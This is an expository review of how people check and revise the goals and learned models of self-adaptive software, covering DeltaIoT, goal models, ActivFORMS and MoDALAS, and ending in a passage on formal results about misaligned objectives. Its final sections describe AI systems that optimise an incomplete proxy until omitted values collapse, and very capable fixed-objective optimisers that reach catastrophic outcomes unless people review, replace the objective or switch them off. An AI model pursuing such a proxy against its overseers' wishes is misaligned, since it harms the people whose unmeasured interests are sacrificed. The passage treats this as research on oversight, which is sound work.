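# Human review of goals and learned models in self-adaptive systems

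## What a self-adaptive system is and what a human review of it checks

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings while it runs, and reconfigures itself to keep meeting goals that people set. Cloud services that add servers when traffic rises can work this way, as can sensor networks and underwater vehicles. Engineers build such systems because operating conditions are hard to predict and expensive to handle by hand. Many now also learn from data which configurations will work best. In a human review, people check whether the running system's goals still express what they want, and whether its learned models still lead to decisions that serve those goals.

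The idea owes much to IBM, which warned in a 2001 manifesto that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to install, configure and maintain. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described the proposed remedy as systems that manage themselves once administrators have given them high-level objectives. The researchers expected software to collect information for administrators at first, later suggest actions, and eventually make the lower-level decisions itself, leaving people with fewer and mostly higher-level decisions.

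This arrangement depends heavily on the goals being right. Kephart and Chess expected self-management to reduce human error overall but greatly magnify the consequences of any error people make in specifying goals. Such errors would also be hard to trace, because a goal affects the system's configuration only indirectly. As a partial defence, they proposed that systems protect themselves from goals that are inconsistent, implausible, dangerous or impossible to meet with the available resources. But a goal that was right three years ago and that nobody wants any more can still be consistent, plausible, safe and achievable, so an automatic filter of this kind would probably accept it.

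### The feedback loop

Self-adaptation has no single agreed definition. *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2020) combines two common ones. The first describes a self-adaptive system from the outside, as one that handles changes in its environment, itself and its goals with little or no human intervention. The second divides the system into two distinct parts. The managed system does the work for users. The managing system, which consists of a feedback loop and its goals, observes the managed system and reconfigures it.

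Weyns illustrates the split between managed and managing systems with a health-assistance service. The managed system analyses patients' vital signs, then orders medication from a pharmacy or alerts medical staff. It relies on outside providers whose failure rates and prices vary. The managing system tracks both and switches providers. Patients care about the medication and the alerts, and have no reason to notice the switching as long as it goes well.

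Most managing systems follow the MAPE-K scheme (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge), which goes back to Kephart and Chess. The monitor collects data about the managed system and its environment. The analyser checks whether the current configuration meets the goals and, if it does not, estimates how the alternatives would perform. The planner picks the best alternative and works out the steps to reach it, and the executor carries them out. All four use the shared knowledge, which holds models of the system, its environment and its goals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still use the scheme in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* to organise their survey of what language models could add to the field.

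The loop can only use machine-readable goals, which engineers call adaptation goals. *Reducing Large Adaptation Spaces in Self-Adaptive Systems Using Machine Learning* (Quin, Weyns and Gheibi, 2023) distinguishes three types. A threshold goal keeps a quantity above or below a limit, such as a failure rate under 10%. An optimisation goal makes a quantity as small or as large as possible. A setpoint goal keeps a quantity *q* within a margin ε of a target μ, so that |*q* − μ| < ε. The paper's example is an average cost of 8 cents per service call, give or take 1 cent.

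### DeltaIoT, a campus sensor network

DeltaIoT is a network of small battery-powered sensors, called motes, at the computer science campus of KU Leuven in Belgium. Iftikhar, Ramachandran and colleagues released it with a simulator (*DeltaIoT*, 2017) so that researchers could compare self-adaptation methods on the same problem. The original network has 25 motes, which relay each other's messages by long-range radio to a central gateway. Without self-adaptation, engineers either tune the network by hand or give it more transmission power than it usually needs.

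*Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) uses a version of the network with 16 motes that carry temperature, motion and RFID sensors. The people responsible for the network want low packet loss (few messages that never arrive) and low energy use. These goals conflict, because a stronger radio signal loses fewer messages but drains the battery faster. Two conditions also vary beyond anyone's control. The number of messages depends partly on how many people are near the sensors, and other networks or the weather interfere with the radio links.

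The network runs in cycles of a few minutes. In each cycle, the managing system at the gateway can change each mote's transmission power and how each mote with two outgoing links divides its messages between them. Measured signal quality determines the power settings, so the managing system only has to choose how to divide the messages. Four motes have two outgoing links, and each can split its messages in six ways (0/100, 20/80, 40/60 and so on), which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 possible configurations.

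Gheibi and Weyns express the goals as a ranking of classes of outcomes rather than as thresholds. Each configuration is a point on a chart of packet loss against energy use. The stakeholders, meaning the people with an interest in how the network performs, select groups of points that they think belong together. The software fits a bell-shaped probability distribution to each group, and each distribution defines a class of outcomes. The stakeholders then rank the classes. Someone who cares more about losing messages than draining batteries puts the classes with low packet loss at the top.

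For each decision, the monitor records the current interference and message load. The analyser takes the configurations in random order and, for each, runs a simulation-based verifier that estimates packet loss and energy use under those conditions. A classifier assigns each pair of estimates to the class that fits it best. The analyser stops once it finds a configuration in the top-ranked class. If there is none, it looks for one in the next class down. The planner and executor then apply the chosen configuration.

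### From objective to decision

This procedure goes from a high-level objective to a decision in several steps, each of which can fail even if the others work. It starts with an objective in people's own terms, which is to know what is happening on the campus and act on it without constantly changing batteries. The ranking of classes turns that objective into an adaptation goal. The classifier, which is the learned model here, sorts predicted outcomes into the ranked classes, and the system uses the result to decide which mote sends what along which network link.

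A goal can become outdated when people's needs change. In an invented but plausible example, the university starts using the motion sensors to alert guards to intruders at night. Losing a message from a mote beside a door now matters much more than losing a temperature reading, but the goal still counts packet loss across the whole network. The guards will still miss alarms even if the classifier is accurate and every decision lands in the top-ranked class. Retraining the classifier on fresh data would not help, because the fault is in the goal people set.

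Gheibi and Weyns give an example of the opposite case. Construction begins on the campus, and equipment or physical obstacles add noise on certain links. Configurations that route messages over those links now lose more packets or use more energy. What people want hasn't changed, and the ranking is still as good as before for the outcomes it covers. But the classifier learned its classes from the old conditions. Some of those classes may now be empty, and many configurations may produce outcomes that belong to none of them. The system can then choose a poor configuration when a better one is available.

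This second case also shows that goals and models are not always clearly separate. The classes in DeltaIoT come from the stakeholders' own selections, so the software can detect a new cluster of outcomes but has no basis for ranking it. The ranking depends on stakeholders' preferences about how much packet loss to tolerate for a given energy saving, in a region of the chart that nobody had considered before. Gheibi and Weyns therefore let an operator rank the new classes on the stakeholders' behalf, and then tested this arrangement in simulation.

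### Goal validation and the model fidelity check

Goal validation means checking that the adaptation goals still express the high-level objectives. Checking model fidelity means determining whether the learned models still lead to decisions that serve those goals. The two checks need different evidence, though reviewers may be tempted to use the system's performance figures for both.

The trouble is that those figures take the goals as given. To summarise how well DeltaIoT performs, Gheibi and Weyns compute a utility score:

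*U* = 0.2 × (energy score) + 0.8 × (packet-loss score)

The packet-loss score falls linearly from 1 at no loss to 0 at total loss. The energy score is 1 below 14.5 millicoulombs of battery charge and 0 above 15. Suppose the energy score has a weight of 0.2 and the packet-loss score a weight of 0.8. A made-up configuration A that loses 10% of packets and uses 15.2 millicoulombs scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A made-up configuration B that loses 30% and uses 14.4 scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, so B wins. If the weights change to 0.1 and 0.9, A rises to 0.81 and B falls to 0.73, so A wins. Only the people who hold the objective can decide which pair of weights is right, because no sensor measurement can determine it.

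Gheibi and Weyns acknowledge that the utility score depends on the chosen weights and curves, and they propose another measure, the ranking satisfaction mean. It compares the classifier in use with an ideal one, which sorts every configuration correctly:

RSM = Σ(*rᵢ* − *bᵢ*) / (*n*(*m* − 1))

*n* is the number of cycles and *m* is the number of ranked classes. In cycle *i*, *rᵢ* is the rank of the configuration the system chose, and *bᵢ* is the rank of the one it would have chosen with the ideal classifier. A value of 0 means that the classifier did as well as the ideal, and 1 is the worst possible result. This metric seems good for a model fidelity check because it measures decisions rather than raw predictive accuracy. But it assumes that the ranking still reflects what stakeholders want. If their preferences changed and nobody updated the ranking, a classifier that scored 0 could keep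 scoring 0.

So validating goals requires evidence from outside the loop, which can come from asking people directly or from looking at consequences that the goals leave out, such as the guards' missed alarms. How to do this while a system runs is largely unresolved. Pfister's (2025) plan for doctoral research, *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems*, lists validating human values at run time among the open questions.

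Software can do much more of the model fidelity check, because outcomes are soon known. A few minutes after a decision, a program can compare the network's actual packet loss with the estimate. But this comparison can miss some errors. In the design by Quin and colleagues, a learned model filters the configurations before the slower verifier examines them, and the system then retrains the model on the verifier's results. If an outdated model wrongly discards a good configuration, the verifier never examines it, so the system gets no new data to correct the mistake. The records could show no problem while the system overlooks its best options. A careful reviewer would want to test some of the discarded configurations as well.

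### Kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time that makes a goal or a model less accurate. Gheibi and Weyns describe three kinds that affect learned models. Here, *X* stands for the inputs a model receives and *Y* for the outcome it predicts.

In covariate drift, the distribution of the inputs *X* changes, but the probability of the outcome *Y* given *X* stays the same. This can happen to a business that classifies its customers by social and economic factors when the make-up of its customer base changes. The old rule may still be correct, but the model now has to apply it to kinds of customer that were rare in its training data.

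In target drift, by contrast, the inputs look the same as before but now mean something else, so the probability of *Y* given *X* has changed. Gheibi and Weyns give the example of network intrusion detection, where the same burst of traffic may come from an attack or from ordinary users at the weekend. A monitor that checks only the inputs cannot detect this change.

The third kind, novel class appearance, occurs when outcomes belong to no known class, such as a new type of cyberattack. Before the attack appears, its probability in the data is zero, so training cannot prepare a model for it. The construction work on the DeltaIoT campus can also produce such outcomes.

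What people want from a system can also change, even when the data stays the same. In Weyns's health-assistance service, the stakeholders may decide that the permitted failure rate is too high, and fixing that may only require replacing one number. They may also decide that response time matters, and then engineers have to add a goal and change the managing system so that it weighs three goals instead of two. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, therefore counts goals among the sources of uncertainty in these systems, along with models, resources and the environment.

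Drift may be sudden or gradual, and it may recur. An outlier, such as an afternoon of heavy packet loss during a storm, differs from drift because the data soon returns to its earlier pattern. It is therefore a poor reason to rewrite a goal or retrain a model.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People can take part in a self-adaptive system in several ways, and their role affects which of these failures they are likely to catch.

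The closest form of involvement is approving decisions one at a time. Weyns describes a managing system that detects a possible threat and checks with a stakeholder before it reconfigures anything. Engineers call this a human in the loop, although usage varies. Pfister uses the term when people make the decisions at key points, while Mahdavi Hezavehi uses it for any operator who helps carry out the managing system's functions. Approval suits rare, important decisions but is a poor fit for DeltaIoT. If a cycle lasted ten minutes, someone would have to confirm 144 configurations a day, each picked from 1,296. Pfister lists this mismatch between the pace of people and machines as one of the obstacles to bringing people into feedback loops.

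With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. The supervisor's display will often show the same quantities that the goals mention. Someone watching DeltaIoT's packet loss would probably spot the trouble from the construction work, but could watch for months without learning that the guards were missing alarms. Li and colleagues treat acquiring user preferences as one of the basic design principles for supervised systems, and they survey work in which language models infer those preferences from users' feedback. That would bring changes in what users want into the system sooner, but the inferred preferences come from another learned model, which can also go out of date.

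In a periodic review, the reviewer examines the goals and models themselves rather than any single configuration, and has hours or days instead of minutes. Weyns's diagram of a self-adaptive system already allows for this, since it separates the connection through which stakeholders support the loop's decisions as it runs from the one through which they change the goals or the loop itself. He says that such changes begin with the stakeholders, who have either observed something in the running system or come to want something else. A periodic review adds timing, which the diagram does not specify, through a review interval (the set time between two reviews) and review triggers (events that call for an early review). With ten-minute cycles and a review every ninety days, an outdated goal could still govern almost 13,000 decisions before anyone examined it.

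## Engineering designs that keep goals explicit and open to change

A reviewer who finds an outdated goal needs a way to change it, preferably without shutting the system down. This is hard if programmers built the goal into the code and nobody can say which lines express it. Several research groups have therefore designed systems that, while running, keep their goals as separate, readable objects. Some of these designs are only proposals, but others are working demonstrators, and one team used its design to add a goal to a live sensor network.

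A demonstrator shows that a design can be built and that it works as intended under the tested conditions. The demonstrations described here mostly tested the software. Tests with people are needed to learn whether a user would notice an outdated goal or choose a better replacement.

### Goal models at run time

A goal model breaks a goal down into smaller goals, and those into tasks that a person or program can carry out. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, in *Requirements-Driven Software Evolution*, use the example of a program that schedules meetings. Scheduling a meeting involves describing it, collecting the participants' timetables, finding a time and booking a room. The model records alternatives, such as collecting timetables by phone, by e-mail or from a shared calendar. It also lists assumptions, for instance that enough rooms are available, and attaches measurable tests to vague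 aims such as good participation.

Engineers usually draw such models while designing a system. *Requirements reflection* (Bencomo, Whittle and colleagues, 2010) proposed making requirements available as objects in the running program, so that a system could inspect them. This extends computational reflection, an established technique that lets a program observe and sometimes modify its own behaviour. Programmers had mostly applied reflection to a system's architecture or implementation, and Bencomo and colleagues knew of no approach that fully supported it for requirements. *Requirements aware systems* (Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, 2010) cited architecture descriptions as an encouraging precedent. Engineers had thought of them only as design documents until reflection allowed running systems to use them to reconfigure themselves. The practical motive, according to a project description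 on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, is that critical requirements must hold before, during and after any change to a running system.

Souza and colleagues built a prototype, Zanshin, that implements part of these research agendas. Each goal, task and assumption is a class in the running program. Whenever someone starts pursuing a goal, such as scheduling a meeting, the software creates an instance of that goal's class and records whether the attempt succeeds. Changes can therefore apply to one instance or to the whole class. Dropping a requirement for an instance affects only that meeting, while dropping it for the class affects every meeting from then on. A reviewer would mainly want to know about changes to the class, which in effect give the system a new goal.

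A run-time goal model shows a reviewer which goals the system is pursuing, but not whether people still want them, because it contains only what someone put into it. In the hypothetical case of the campus guards, the model would list packet loss and energy use but nothing about alarms. Reflection also doesn't determine who may edit the model.

### Awareness requirements

Once requirements are objects, engineers can write requirements about them. Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues (2011), in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*, define an awareness requirement as one that refers to the success or failure of another requirement or of an assumption. Their examples come from an ambulance dispatch system, in which staff check whether several callers are reporting the same emergency. One of them reads:

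SuccessRate(Search call database, 95%, 7 days)

This requirement means that at least 95% of searches of the call database should succeed each week. If staff ran 400 searches in a week, up to 20 could fail. Other awareness requirements concern trends (a success rate should not fall two months in a row) or delays (staff should decide within five minutes whether a call is a duplicate).

An awareness requirement can also refer to another awareness requirement. In the same system, the weekly 95% target should be met at least 75% of the time over a month. After one bad week, the software might only tag calls as possibly ambiguous. Two bad weeks out of four would violate the monthly requirement, and Souza and colleagues suggest that the database problems might then need deeper analysis. The monthly requirement is therefore a natural trigger for people to investigate the cause of the failures the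 software has counted.

Analysts write awareness requirements with the stakeholders before the system runs. The resulting record of which requirements failed, and how often, is useful for checking model fidelity but less useful for validating goals. For example, if a job has changed, a database search can succeed 99% of the time and still return the wrong kind of information for it. No awareness requirement will fail in that case unless someone defined success differently.

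### Evolution requirements

An awareness requirement identifies a failure but not the response to it. Souza and colleagues therefore add evolution requirements, which specify how another requirement should change when a condition holds. Each is a rule with an event, a condition and an action.

In their meeting scheduler example, the success rate for collecting timetables should not fall two weeks in a row. If it does, the software replaces this requirement with a weaker one, that the rate should not fall three weeks in a row. The software may do this at most once a trimester, and after that it warns the IT support staff instead. Suppose the weekly rates are 90%, 86% and 81%. The second fall breaks the original requirement, so the software relaxes it. If the next week's rate is 77%, the relaxed requirement fails as well, and the staff receive a warning.

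Zanshin works through such responses in an order that stakeholders can set by preference. After each failure, it checks whether the problem is over, which can include asking a person to confirm. If not, it uses the first response whose condition holds. If none applies, it aborts the operation, which can mean anything from showing an error message to shutting down completely.

Souza and colleagues tried this on a simulated ambulance dispatch system, with requirements based on the official inquiry into the failure of the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch. In one run, staff could not register an emergency call. Zanshin made the system retry after five seconds. When the retry failed, Zanshin switched off automatic detection of the caller's location so that staff would enter it by hand, and the registration went through. The dispatch system was a stand-in program that acknowledged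 instructions and produced scripted failures, so the run shows that the rules execute in the right order but is little evidence of whether they were good rules for dispatching ambulances. Souza and colleagues do not claim that their approach would have saved the London system.

In both examples, stakeholders decide in advance how goals may change. The running software then makes the changes, and people may learn of them late or never. The timetable rule includes no warning about the first relaxation. Only three of the sixteen awareness requirements in the ambulance simulation have a listed response that notifies a person or hands the problem to one.

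### Automatic revision and the changes nobody foresaw

There is a reasonable case for letting software revise goals under pre-written conditions. It can respond within seconds, even when the people with authority over the goals are asleep. Stakeholders can discuss the rules calmly beforehand instead of improvising during a failure. Souza and colleagues argue that because each change is explicit, engineers can analyse its effects before it happens. Reviewers can also read the rules, which they can't do with an operator's unwritten habits.

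Well-written rules can also limit the damage. One rule in the ambulance simulation applies when the rate of on-time arrivals keeps falling. It relaxes the requirement about the trend by measuring it over a longer period, which gives the system more time to recover, but it also raises the required share of on-time arrivals from 75% to 80%.

Other rules only loosen the goal. In the 2011 ambulance example, 60% of ambulances should arrive within ten minutes and 80% within fifteen. When the service misses these targets, the system sends a message to all its users. To avoid repeating the message, Souza and colleagues propose a rule that lowers both targets by ten percentage points after a failure, to 50% and 70%, so that users get another message only if the service gets worse. But the rule as described has no lower limit, so a second failure would presumably bring the targets down to 40% and 60%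 without anyone deciding that this level of service was acceptable. Setting a minimum and notifying whoever is responsible for the targets would fix much of the problem.

The more serious objection, which Souza and colleagues concede, is that nobody can foresee every condition. A new law may impose a requirement that no rule covers. Even when a change is foreseen, the software can switch to a replacement requirement only if programmers have already implemented it. The rules also depend on the existing model. In the demonstrations, they respond to failures of requirements that the model already contains. If none of DeltaIoT's goals covers alarms, a missed alarm breaks no requirement, so it triggers no rule.

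Adding rules helps only up to a point, because the effects of any one edit become harder to work out as the rule set grows. Two rules may also conflict when they apply at the same moment. Souza and colleagues leave such conflicts to the system's designers, although a similar framework called FLAGS does handle them. The Souza prototype also can't deal with several failures at once or help weigh one response against another. After the timetable failure, for instance, relaxing the requirement is cheaper but riskier than calling in IT staff. Which response should come first depends on how much the organisation cares about cost and risk, and those priorities may change.

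Automatic revision seems suitable for bounded adjustments to quantities that people already know they care about. It can't replace goal validation, because a concern missing from the goals is also likely to be missing from the rules. Reviewers also have to check the rules, since stakeholders may have agreed last year to relaxations that current stakeholders would refuse. Souza and colleagues say that their framework could respond to scheduled events as well as failures, so a rule could at least notify the person responsible for a goal when its review is due.

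### The three-layer architecture and ActivFORMS

People need a way to give a running system new goals when changes arise that nobody specified in advance. Kramer and Magee's 2007 reference model assigns this task to the top of three layers. The bottom layer contains the components that do the system's work. The middle layer, change management, uses existing plans to reconfigure those components when conditions change. The top layer, goal management, produces new plans when no existing plan fits or when someone introduces a new goal. It can work more slowly than the lower layers, which react quickly. The model does not specify who may introduce a new goal or what they should examine before doing so.

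In *ActivFORMS*, Weyns and Iftikhar (2019) built a version of this architecture and tried it on DeltaIoT. Their approach has four stages. Engineers design and verify the feedback loop, deploy it, let it adapt the network, and change its goals and models while it runs. The fourth stage corresponds to Kramer and Magee's goal management.

1. Stakeholders ask for a change. The network already had to keep packet loss below 10% and use as little energy as possible. The new requirement was that the average delay of messages over 12 hours should be less than 5% of the network's 9.5-minute cycle, or about 28 seconds.
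2. A designer turns the request into an adaptation goal. Here it was a short function that returns "true" if a configuration's delay is no more than 5% of the cycle.
3. The designer builds a model that predicts the new quantity. For each possible configuration, the delay model simulates the network 30 times under current traffic and averages the results.
4. The designer updates the feedback loop to use the goal. The analyser now also checks for long delays and full message queues, and the planner rejects configurations that would be too slow.
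5. The designer verifies the new loop with a model checker, a program that explores the loop's possible behaviours. It checks, for example, that the loop can't get stuck and that the executor eventually carries out every step in a plan. Simple stand-ins play the part of the network during this check.
6. An operator loads the verified models. An update manager then waits until the monitor, analyser, planner and executor are all idle, so that the swap can't interrupt a half-finished adaptation.
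7. The software that executes the models halts the old ones, saves their state and queues any incoming signals. It loads the new models, copies the old values into them, sets initial values for anything new and restarts the loop. It then processes the queued signals in order of arrival.

Weyns and Iftikhar tested this on the physical network with 15 motes. They ran it for 12 hours with the two original goals, then added the delay goal and ran it for another 12. The averages were:

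| | Two goals | With the delay goal |
|---|---|---|
| Delay (share of a cycle) | 18.6% | 0.00% |
| Packet loss | 5.78% | 7.10% |
| Energy use (coulombs) | 12.47 | 12.72 |
| Verification time per adaptation (seconds) | 24.29 | 46.22 |

The delay disappeared, with slightly worse results for messages and energy, and packet loss stayed under its limit. This was a single trial, and its two halves ran at different times, so changes in traffic or radio interference may explain some of the smaller differences. The drop in delay is probably too large for that explanation, so it is good evidence that engineers can give a real, running system a goal that its original version lacked.

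The trial gives much less evidence about whether a new goal is the right one. The stakeholders ask for a change, the designer interprets it, and the operator installs the result. The designer sees verification results and predicted trade-offs, but the procedure has no step for the stakeholders to confirm that the short function in step 2 matches what they meant. The model checker would accept a delay limit of either 5% or 50%, since the loop can pursue both correctly. A limit that is too strict could also increase energy use, because the network falls back to full transmission power and duplicate messages if no configuration meets the goals. In a separate comparison on the same network, those settings used 17.2 coulombs, against 12.5 with self-adaptation.

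The guards' missed alarms show a limit of the approach. A reviewer who discovered the problem might ask for a goal about messages lost from the motes beside doors. But DeltaIoT's probe, the interface that reports on the network, gives packet loss only for the network as a whole. A designer could try to estimate each mote's losses from the quality of its radio links. Measuring them directly would probably mean changing the probe, and ActivFORMS only supports changes to the feedback loop. Its current version also excludes goals about rare events, such as break-ins.

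### MoDALAS and trust in learned components

A system can have the right goal, correctly installed, and still fail to meet it because of a learned model. Langford, Chan and colleagues (2021) address this case in *MoDALAS*, a framework for autonomous systems with learned components. Such a component may be reliable in conditions that resemble its training but unpredictable in others. MoDALAS evaluates a goal model while the system runs to decide whether the component can be expected to work as needed in the current conditions.

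A rover might use a camera and a trained object detector to avoid obstacles. Before deployment, engineers test the detector under difficult conditions, such as dust of varying thickness. They use the results to train a second model that predicts how well the detector will perform in given conditions. During operation, the software feeds this prediction into the goal model. If the predicted performance is good, the goal of detecting obstacles counts as achievable and the rover carries on. If the dust is too thick, the goal fails in the model, and the rover can slow down or stop before it hits anything.

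This model fidelity check is useful because it tests whether the component is good enough for a particular goal in the current conditions. The same component could be acceptable for one task and unacceptable for another. MoDALAS responds to problems by changing the system's behavior, whereas Gheibi and Weyns's lifelong learning loop updates the learned model itself.

Developers write the goal model and choose the test conditions beforehand, so they would also have to revise them. Their evidence is the detector's record in those tests. The weak point is the second model, which also learned from data and may be wrong about conditions the engineers never tried. Someone therefore has to check that model from time to time, for instance by comparing its predictions with what the detector actually missed. If the rover's job changes so that it should stop for animals it could once ignore, the framework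 will keep evaluating the old goal.

### Human values as checkable rules

The goals discussed so far concern quantities such as delay and packet loss, which are fairly easy to state. People also want systems to respect their privacy or their right to refuse. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns such values into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which software can check for conflicts.

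A SLEEC rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional deadlines and exceptions. One rule for a network of wearable health sensors requires the system to give the user an explanation within two minutes of any adaptation. Lawyers, doctors and ethicists can read rules like this without learning to program.

Analysts start with a value and the people it affects. For the health sensors, the value is the patient's autonomy. The analysts choose something observable to represent it, in this case consent, and write the goal that the system should monitor only the vital signs the patient has authorised. They break the goal into tasks such as explaining the purpose of monitoring and obtaining consent. A program uses fixed templates to translate the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules, and a checker called LEGOS-SLEEC looks for situations in which two rules conflict.

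A conflict between two rules was found when a patient who was being tracked outdoors switched from full to partial consent. One rule prohibited tracking after the switch. The other required the system to pursue outdoor tracking within 300 seconds of its start. The system could not obey both, so its controller would have become stuck.

Silva Junior and colleagues then brought together two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the sensor network, and gave them the goal model and the checker's diagnosis. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it after consent becomes partial. They also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking, and the program generated a new set of rules.

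The checker worked well here, finding a real conflict before anyone built the system and showing which goals were involved. The negotiation is harder to judge because no patient took part, and a patient who withdraws consent to outdoor tracking may not think that anonymous outdoor tracking honours the request. The revised rules may well be free of conflict, but the checker tests only whether rules are compatible with each other. Determining whether they still reflect autonomy requires goal validation, since consent was only ever a proxy for autonomy.

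Silva Junior and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary, and it covered only the design stage. They also propose that stakeholders settle conflicts while the system runs and record their reasons, which later reviewers or third-party auditors could consult. In the tested version, analysts and engineers could change the goals, using a list of conflicts as evidence. Evidence about how patients experienced the system would have to come from another source.

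### Human interaction at each step of the loop

In most of these designs, people act before the loop runs or step in from outside to change it. *Extending MAPE-K to Support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) makes them part of the loop. Its framework, MAPE-K HMT, adds interaction with people to monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and maintains models at run time to support that interaction. The aim is for people and machines to work together more closely than they do when people only approve or supervise decisions. The paper illustrates the framework with drones that assist emergency responders.

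In a search for someone missing near a river, for example, rescuers and software could work together at each step. During monitoring, a rescuer can report a footprint that no camera has picked up. During analysis, the software can explain why it ranks one stretch of the bank as more promising, and the rescuer can point out that the path there is closed. They can then adjust the search plan together. During execution, the rescuer can take over one drone while the others continue, provided that both sides keep track of who controls each drone.

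This gives people far more evidence than a chart of the system's performance, and they can contribute information the sensors don't capture. A rescuer may notice that the goal itself is wrong, for example if the drones are covering as much ground as possible when the missing person is a small child who can't have gone far. The interaction makes it easy to point this out and redirect the search immediately.

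But a correction made during one search may not change the goals the drones start with next time. The framework includes guidelines and worked examples, but no experiment on whether people catch bad goals. Rescuers will also have little time during an emergency to consider whether the standard search goals still make sense. Someone would need to collect their corrections afterwards and look for a pattern. If crews have overridden the same search goal on nine of the last ten missions, the goal probably needs changing.

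## Formal models of fixed, corrected and changing objectives

Designs such as ActivFORMS let people change a running system's goals. Whether this matters much depends on how much harm an incomplete goal does if left uncorrected, and on whether occasional corrections are enough. Mathematical models help answer both questions because the modeller specifies what people want and can compare it exactly with what the system delivers.

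A proof also covers every system that meets its assumptions, whereas the ActivFORMS trial covered one network for a day. But real systems may not meet those assumptions, so the assumptions need as much attention as the theorems.

### An objective that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world, *s*, by L attributes that a person values. The person's utility, *U*(*s*), rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where the constraint function *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value, *bᵢ*.

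The person can change the world only through the system, and gives it a proxy objective that covers J attributes, with J smaller than L. This proxy is the system's only connection to what the person wants. The system then changes the state gradually, always through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Suppose the proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it covers, and the state settles at some point *s\**. Then, by Theorem 1, every attribute *k* that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, *s\*ₖ* = *bₖ*.

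The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum at *s\**. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy covers. The new state would be possible and would have a higher proxy value, so the system would not have settled at *s\**.

This doesn't yet show that the person is worse off, because the minimum might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for a serious loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimisation *u*-costly if driving the proxy to its highest attainable value drives true utility to *u* or below. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

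- For every *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- For every *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever *bₖ* < *B*.

Loosely, the first condition means that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. The second means that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Better optimisation methods don't help, since the result holds for any method that eventually maximises the proxy.

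### The content-recommendation case

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with software that ranks posts for users. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being extremely hard.

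To illustrate this case with easy arithmetic, suppose the ranking starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. The system then raises revenue and engagement quality equally, using up diversity and well-being equally.

| State | Proxy (first two) | True utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
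| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy at first raises utility to its maximum of 20. After that, the proxy keeps improving while utility falls. The trade-off is worst in the last step, when the proxy gains about 0.14 and the omitted attributes lose 2. Utility ends at 14.1 whichever pair of attributes the proxy includes. Experiments on language models have since measured a similar rise and fall.

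The omitted attributes stop at 0 on this path, so it doesn't show the unlimited loss in Theorem 2. An invented case with two attributes, *p* and *q*, does. Utility is *p* + *q*, the constraint is e^*p* + e^*q* ≤ 2, and the system starts at *p* = *q* = 0 and maximises *p* alone. However far *q* falls, *p* stays below ln 2 (about 0.69). Utility therefore ends at about −9.3 if *q* can fall to −10, and at about −99.3 if it can fall to −100.

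The compactness condition rules out cases where attributes trade at a constant rate. If the constraint were *p* + *q* ≤ 0, each unit taken from *q* would allow *p* to rise by a full unit, and utility could stay at 0 indefinitely. Real trade-offs more often get worse the further they are pushed. The tenth advertisement on a page probably earns less than the first and annoys people more.

How far these results apply to a self-adaptive system depends on how freely the system can trade one outcome for another. DeltaIoT can choose among only 1,296 configurations, and one that loses fewer packets overall will often lose fewer of the guards' alarms too. Omitting the alarms from the objective would then do less harm than the theorems suggest. A ranking system with millions of posts to arrange has far more ways to improve its score while making something unmeasured worse.

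### Fixed objectives and very capable systems

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens when an optimiser becomes much more capable while its objective stays fixed and scores only outcomes. It compares two baselines. The first is a system whose behaviour reflects no information about its environment or its designer's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is a system that understands its environment perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to those wishes, and it may rearrange the world in ways that nobody can live with.

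Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective performs catastrophically unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

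The argument depends on the second baseline lying far below the first, which seems plausible for a superintelligent robot but much less so for a controller that sets radio power. It also suggests that restricting the available configurations can itself be a safeguard. One can infer from the paper's information measure that a reviewer who only answers "approve" or "reject" conveys at most one bit about what they want, and that explaining which outcomes they would have preferred, and why, can convey much more.

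### Correcting the proxy at regular intervals

In practice, people revise objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore extend their model so that a person reviews the system at intervals of length δ. At each review, the person sees every state so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the system off.

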